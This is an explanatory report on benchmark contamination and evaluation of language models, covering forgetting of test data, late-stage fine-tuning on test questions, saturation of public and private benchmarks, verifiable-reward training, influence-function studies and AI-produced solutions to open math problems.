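One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is γ and the weight decay is λ, a fraction (1 − γλ)^T of an update remains after T steps. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was faster than this in the experiments. Bordt and colleagues use the decay formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama estimate assumes a value for the weight decay. Both estimates are indirect, because early text also affects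 the direction of later updates.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect with MATH. They trained models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of text while keeping the number of copies of the test fixed. More text lowered the test loss for models trained on few copies but raised it for models trained on many, because the copies became a smaller share of the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that models of 1 and 8 billion parameters memorized inserted text better when it made up more of the corpus, and could forget text that appeared only early in training.

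A test problem that appears only early in a long pretraining run probably adds little to the final score. But a popular contest problem is likely to appear on many pages, and shuffling the corpus would scatter those copies through the whole run. In Bordt and colleagues' results, evenly spaced copies raised accuracy the most, more than copies bunched near the end. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) also found that evenly spread exposure had the most lasting effect, in models trained for machine translation.

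Bordt and colleagues studied only exact copies of multiple-choice questions seen during pretraining by models of up to 7 billion parameters. In other settings, models can still remember much of what they saw. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, can recite MATH-500 problems.

Developers' own estimates leave it unclear how much their models forgot. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a search for shared 8-grams flagged much of MATH with a low threshold for a match, but found no gain in performance from the overlap. The model may have forgotten the problems, but many of the matches may also have been stock phrases.

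### Exposure in the last stages

When a model sees test problems late in training, little new text follows to make it forget them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* analyzes Llama 2 7B models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the test questions of GSM8K and three other benchmarks. After one pass through the questions, accuracy was on average 6 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, and after the default amount of training the gap was 19 points. These figures account for any change in difficulty caused by paraphrasing, but they understate the inflation if the training also raised scores on the paraphrases.

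Later training can also bring back an effect that seemed to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In one version, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores rose sharply after this, but by the end of pretraining the contaminated and clean versions scored almost the same. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' training problems, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The contaminated versions again scored higher, by more than 2 points in nearly all cases and by up to 4.

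Each of these gaps is uncertain, with a standard error of roughly 2 points for a model that solves about half of GSM8K, not counting variation between training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because most of the gaps point the same way. The experiment could also understate the effect, because the "clean" versions started from published Qwen and Gemma models that may already have been trained on the test problems. Equal scores at the end of pretraining are therefore weak evidence that the effect of contamination has permanently disappeared.

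When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on MATH's official training problems, loss on the test fell for models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test but rose for those trained on more. The heavily contaminated models still improved on altered problems in most cases, so they were apparently learning some mathematics while losing the solutions they had memorized. In models like these, a worse test result after fine-tuning could be a sign of earlier contamination.

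### Public and private benchmarks

These experiments show what exposure can do, but not how much of the general rise in benchmark scores comes from it. If public test problems were the main cause, leading models should bunch together near the top on public benchmarks more than on private ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference in 60 text benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

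saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

An index near 1 means that the top five models are too close to tell apart. On MATH-500, their scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, this 1-point range gives an index of exp(−(1/3.4)²), or about 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. They found no significant difference between public and private benchmarks and conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation.

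If leading models also get similar scores on tests whose problems are private, copies of the test in the training corpus cannot be the only cause. Better models and training on similar problems could have the same effect. This only weakly limits how much of the overall trend contamination can explain, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if half of all private benchmarks were saturated, a random sample of four would contain one or none about 31% of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large difference between public and private benchmarks.

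The index measures only how close the top scores are at one moment, not how fast they rose or how high they are. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only around 79%. Contamination could raise or lower the index, because scores bunch together if all the leading models have seen a test but spread out if only some have.

The labels also depend on a statistical choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of problems in place of the number itself, so MATH-500 counts as about 22 problems. If all 500 were counted, its index would be about 0.14. They report that the order of the benchmarks changes little under the ordinary formula, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than counts of saturated benchmarks.

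Age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. The link with size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Older benchmarks have had more time to enter training corpora, but models have also had more time to improve on them, and the study cannot separate these two effects. The near-perfect scores on AIME 2026 and the small gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k for frontier models are better evidence that much of the progress was real.

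Results across many models don't show how inflated a particular model's score is. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* ranks 47 older public models on original and paraphrased benchmark questions and finds almost the same order (correlation 0.997). The median estimated advantage from the original wording was zero across models and benchmarks, but for one model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, it was 16 points on GSM8K.

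## Does being checkable by derivation make a problem less familiar?

GSM8K, MATH and MBPP are all derivation-checkable, and problems or solutions from all three have turned up in training data. It is still tempting to think that such problems are safer in this respect than questions about dates or birthplaces. The argument goes like this:

1. A person can confirm the answer to a derivation-checkable problem without consulting a source.
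2. A tester can therefore use problems that appear in no source.
3. So the problems that testers actually use are less likely to have been in a model's training corpus.

Anyone can confirm that 360 has 24 divisors by counting them, and a program like RandomCalculation can produce as many new arithmetic problems as a tester wants. Testers can also obtain much harder unpublished problems. According to *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, an article from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, Epoch AI paid up to $1,000 for each problem in one of its benchmarks and collected them through the messaging app Signal to keep them out of text scraped from the internet. For the hardest tier, 30 academics met at Epoch AI's offices and signed non-disclosure agreements.

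Being checkable by derivation does not imply that a problem is less familiar to a model, because a problem that need not be public may still be public. A teacher can write an exam that no student has seen, but students may still have seen the 2015 exam on the school's website. A model's exposure to a problem depends on how many copies were public when the developer collected the training text, and on what the developer added later. The way a person would check the answer affects these factors only indirectly, and for the best-known problem sets the indirect effects seem to make exposure more likely.

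### Why testers use published problems

Grading against an answer key requires someone to have worked out the answers. In an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt remarks that every problem in the benchmarks has been solved by at least one person. The solver could keep the solution private, as Epoch AI's contributors did. But contest archives already hold thousands of problems with reliable answers, and using them takes almost no work. Writing new problems is slow, and testers may have to discard many of them, as Scale AI did for GSM1k.

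People also like to share good problems, usually with solutions, and those solutions spread more easily because readers can check them. Readers can check a stranger's proof on a forum by following it, whereas they have little reason to trust a stranger's claim about a birth year without a source. A student with no reputation can therefore post a solution that others will copy.

A tester who takes a problem from a popular contest has no reason to expect models to be less familiar with it just because its answer can be worked out. Contest problems are not necessarily more familiar to models than facts are, though, since famous birth years also appear on thousands of pages.

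### Training on answers that a program can grade

Developers also seek out derivation-checkable problems as training material, because a program can grade a model's attempts at them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an answer key or a set of tests instead of a person's opinion of the answer. A common version works as follows:

1. The training program picks a problem and has the model attempt it several times.
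2. A grader gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each incorrect attempt a reward of 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's own reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive difference become more probable and attempts with a negative difference become less probable.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts +0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every attempt counts 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that have short, reliable answers and that the current model solves only some of the time, which makes old competition problems an obvious choice.

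This kind of training needs only the final answer, because the model writes its own solutions. If a developer makes ten passes through the data with eight attempts per problem, the model works on each problem 80 times. The training strengthens whatever led to the stored answer. That could easily make a problem more familiar than one web page in a pretraining corpus would, and a search of that corpus would not reveal this exposure.

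A program could grade birth years in the same way, but this would be less useful because a model that doesn't know a birth year can only guess. With a math problem, it may work out the answer in one attempt out of eight, and the method may then help with other problems.

Test problems do get into this kind of data, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did with Olmo 3. Developers can screen for them, but the screening has gaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes comparing complete training instructions with the statements of test problems, but not with their reference answers. A training task that contained the solution to a test problem, but not the problem itself, could have passed. Even perfect screening would leave the model with a lot of practice on similar problems, since that is the purpose of the training.

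### Being right about something new

The argument is stronger for problems that a model has never seen, because familiarity with the method can be enough to solve them. For questions whose answers are checked by looking them up, a model nearly always needs to be familiar with the specific item.

A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model has seen a question before if the model could have worked the answer out. Suppose half the questions on a test are familiar to a model, and it answers 90% of those correctly. If the test is math and the model also solves 60% of the unfamiliar problems, then out of 100 problems it gets 45 familiar and 30 unfamiliar ones right, so 60% of its correct answers are to familiar problems. If the test is about birth years and the model guesses only 5% of the unfamiliar ones correctly, it gets 45 familiar and 2.5 unfamiliar ones right. The familiar share is then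 about 95%, which makes a correct answer strong evidence of exposure. A correct math solution is still weak evidence that the model has seen the problem, and it is not evidence that the model hasn't.

Testers can therefore write math problems that are new to a model and still fair. They can't do this with questions about birth years, because a model's failure to state a fact missing from its training data shows nothing about how well it reasons.

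### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence that models answer math questions by using methods from their training data. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pieces of the models' pretraining text (about 2.5 billion tokens).

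Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question asked for the tallest mountain in the world and its height. The reasoning questions were simple. The smaller model was given arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one was given linear equations, and both were asked for the slope of a line between two points. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time.

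They then ranked the documents with influence functions, the method that Zhang and colleagues used to trace answers back to research papers. The influence of a document on an answer is approximately

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its loss on the document, and f for the log-probability of its answer, including the written steps. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, approximates how the parameters would have shifted if the document had counted slightly more in training. The gradient ∇f converts this shift into a change in the log-probability of the answer. H is far too large to compute for such models, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning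 set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

With the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. (The paper also reports finding the answer to a reasoning question only twice, which would be 5% of 40.) With the larger model, the shares were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, which probably explains the drop from 55% to 30%.

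For the reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Documents with code or formulas for computing a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁. A document that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Control questions that looked like the math problems but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

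Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. The findings about slope formulas support this well. The contrast in how often the answers appeared is weaker evidence, because few complete answers to the reasoning questions seem to have been in the sample, and a missing answer cannot rank highly whatever the model is doing. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample beyond the top 500, they found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For the slope and equation questions, they found answers to three steps in total.

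The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues did not examine the fine-tuning data. They acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample might have had more influence, but think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

The choice of questions is a bigger limitation for judging contamination. People do not discuss the slope between two arbitrary points online the way they discuss an AIME problem. The study shows that models can work from a general procedure, but they might still recall the answer to a contest problem that appears on hundreds of pages. Ruis and colleagues agree that models can overfit to test problems that occur often enough in the training data.

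### Practice for the type of test

Familiarity with a method can distort comparisons between models even if no test problem has leaked. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of an evaluation's tasks to train a model. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data because popular benchmarks are multiple-choice. They don't consider this practice malpractice, unlike training on the test data.

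One remedy for unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. If one model scores 70% and another 55%, but they score 72% and 71% after the same fine-tuning, most of the original gap probably came from the first model's extra training on similar material.

On MMLU, newer models seemed to make better use of pretraining computation than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after the adjustment, old and new models followed the same scaling law, reaching about the same accuracy with the same amount of computation. They also found that the sudden jumps behind "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear once models reach a certain size, largely vanished, and accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller sizes.

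The adjustment equalizes the models' preparation but does not remove it, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how one of them will handle a kind of question that no developer has trained for. Performance on tasks the model was not trained on is a better predictor of that.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are the extreme case, because nobody has solved them and so a corpus cannot contain their solutions. Until recently, models solved too few of them for such problems to be very useful as a test. A speaker at an OpenAI event said people were turning to research problems because models had reached gold-medal level in high-school contests and human-written benchmarks had more or less run out.

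On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

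Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, reports that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust its author or follow the argument, but they have to check what the code proves. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the blog reports that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

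The most striking results are very strong evidence that the model did not simply recall a solution. In one paper, it proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded a strip of any fixed width before, and number theorists would have noticed if someone had. Leech and colleagues add that the Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so there is little doubt about what the code proves. (This result took more than OpenAI's standard procedure.)

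Even so, the model's training data presumably included decades of work on the zeta function, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Training data can't include a published solution to an open problem, but it may include the problem itself, partial results and useful techniques.

For less famous problems, the label "open" can be wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the label meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that solved them, so this was not a case of contamination. But a model trained on those papers could have reproduced the proofs from memory, and many readers would have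 taken them for new. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* mentions a similar case, in which a proof from the company Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

A reader can confirm a proof by working through it, but has to search the mathematical literature for earlier solutions to confirm that the problem was open. The organizers of First Proof, the challenge that the Scientific American article describes, reduced this difficulty by asking 11 mathematicians for problems from their own research and posting encrypted solutions. The mathematicians know that the problems can be solved, so a model's failure on them is easier to interpret than a failure on an open problem.

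Some mathematicians object to using open problems as tests at all. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on September 11, 2026, contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao. They write that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics and its community. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, and producing solutions ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism.

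Missing citations also make it harder to judge what a model contributed, because readers cannot easily tell a new idea from one in the training data. The declaration is not about contamination, however, and the medallists do not argue that models recalled finished solutions. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration more broadly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, and that a community can interpret AI-written proofs as it does human ones.

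Testers can also use each open problem only once, because a published solution may enter the next training corpus. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao says good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" and warns that mathematicians may stop sharing promising research directions. That would leave fewer public problems for such tests.

### From checkable problems to claims nobody can check

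Suppose someone uses a benchmark score to decide how far to trust a model on a claim that nobody can check. In the earlier example, the model scored 75% overall, 90% on the familiar half of the problems and 60% on the unfamiliar half. If the claim is unfamiliar to the model, the relevant figure is 60%. The overall score would be a fair guide to a set of claims only if half of them were familiar. If only a tenth were familiar, the expected accuracy would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 63%.

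Even that calculation may be too generous. Familiarity raised accuracy to 90% because the corpus contained correct solutions. If nobody can check a claim, the corpus may contain only opinions about it, and a model trained on them may repeat a popular mistake.

The 60% is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if it comes from 30 unfamiliar problems. It applies to the new claim only if the problems it was measured on resemble the claim in other ways.

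A claim about a model's ability based on its test results should be limited to problems like those in the test, most obviously in difficulty and subject. Results on grade-school word problems are little evidence of ability in research mathematics, and even within contests, models did much better in number theory than in combinatorics. The problems should also call for methods about as familiar to the model as those in the test. The models in *MATH-Perturb* did much worse once the original method no longer worked, though those problems were also harder.

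How people choose the claims also matters. Benchmark designers choose problems with a definite answer that someone has already found. People often ask about uncheckable claims because nobody has settled them, so these claims may be harder in ways that are hard to foresee. OpenAI's manuscripts show how much selection can matter. The model made progress on only about 9% of the 4,000 open problems that OpenAI chose, but a reader who saw only the 372 published groups of results would think it nearly always does. The 9% is the better guide to its chances on another open problem, provided that the problem resembles those 4,000.

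With verifiable rewards, developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a program can grade, but not on claims that nobody can check. A model may therefore be better at contest problems than at uncheckable claims that seem equally hard, even when the contest problems are new. Testers cannot measure this gap directly, because they would need to know which of the uncheckable claims are true. They can get closer by using questions that experts can answer but a program cannot grade, or predictions whose outcomes will become known later.

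Many uncheckable claims also depend on facts. A question about an unfamiliar legal system may require knowing a particular statute and reasoning soundly from it. A model's record on math problems is evidence only about the reasoning. If the model has a 50% chance of knowing the statute and a 60% chance of reasoning correctly once it does, its chance of reaching the right conclusion in this way is 30%.
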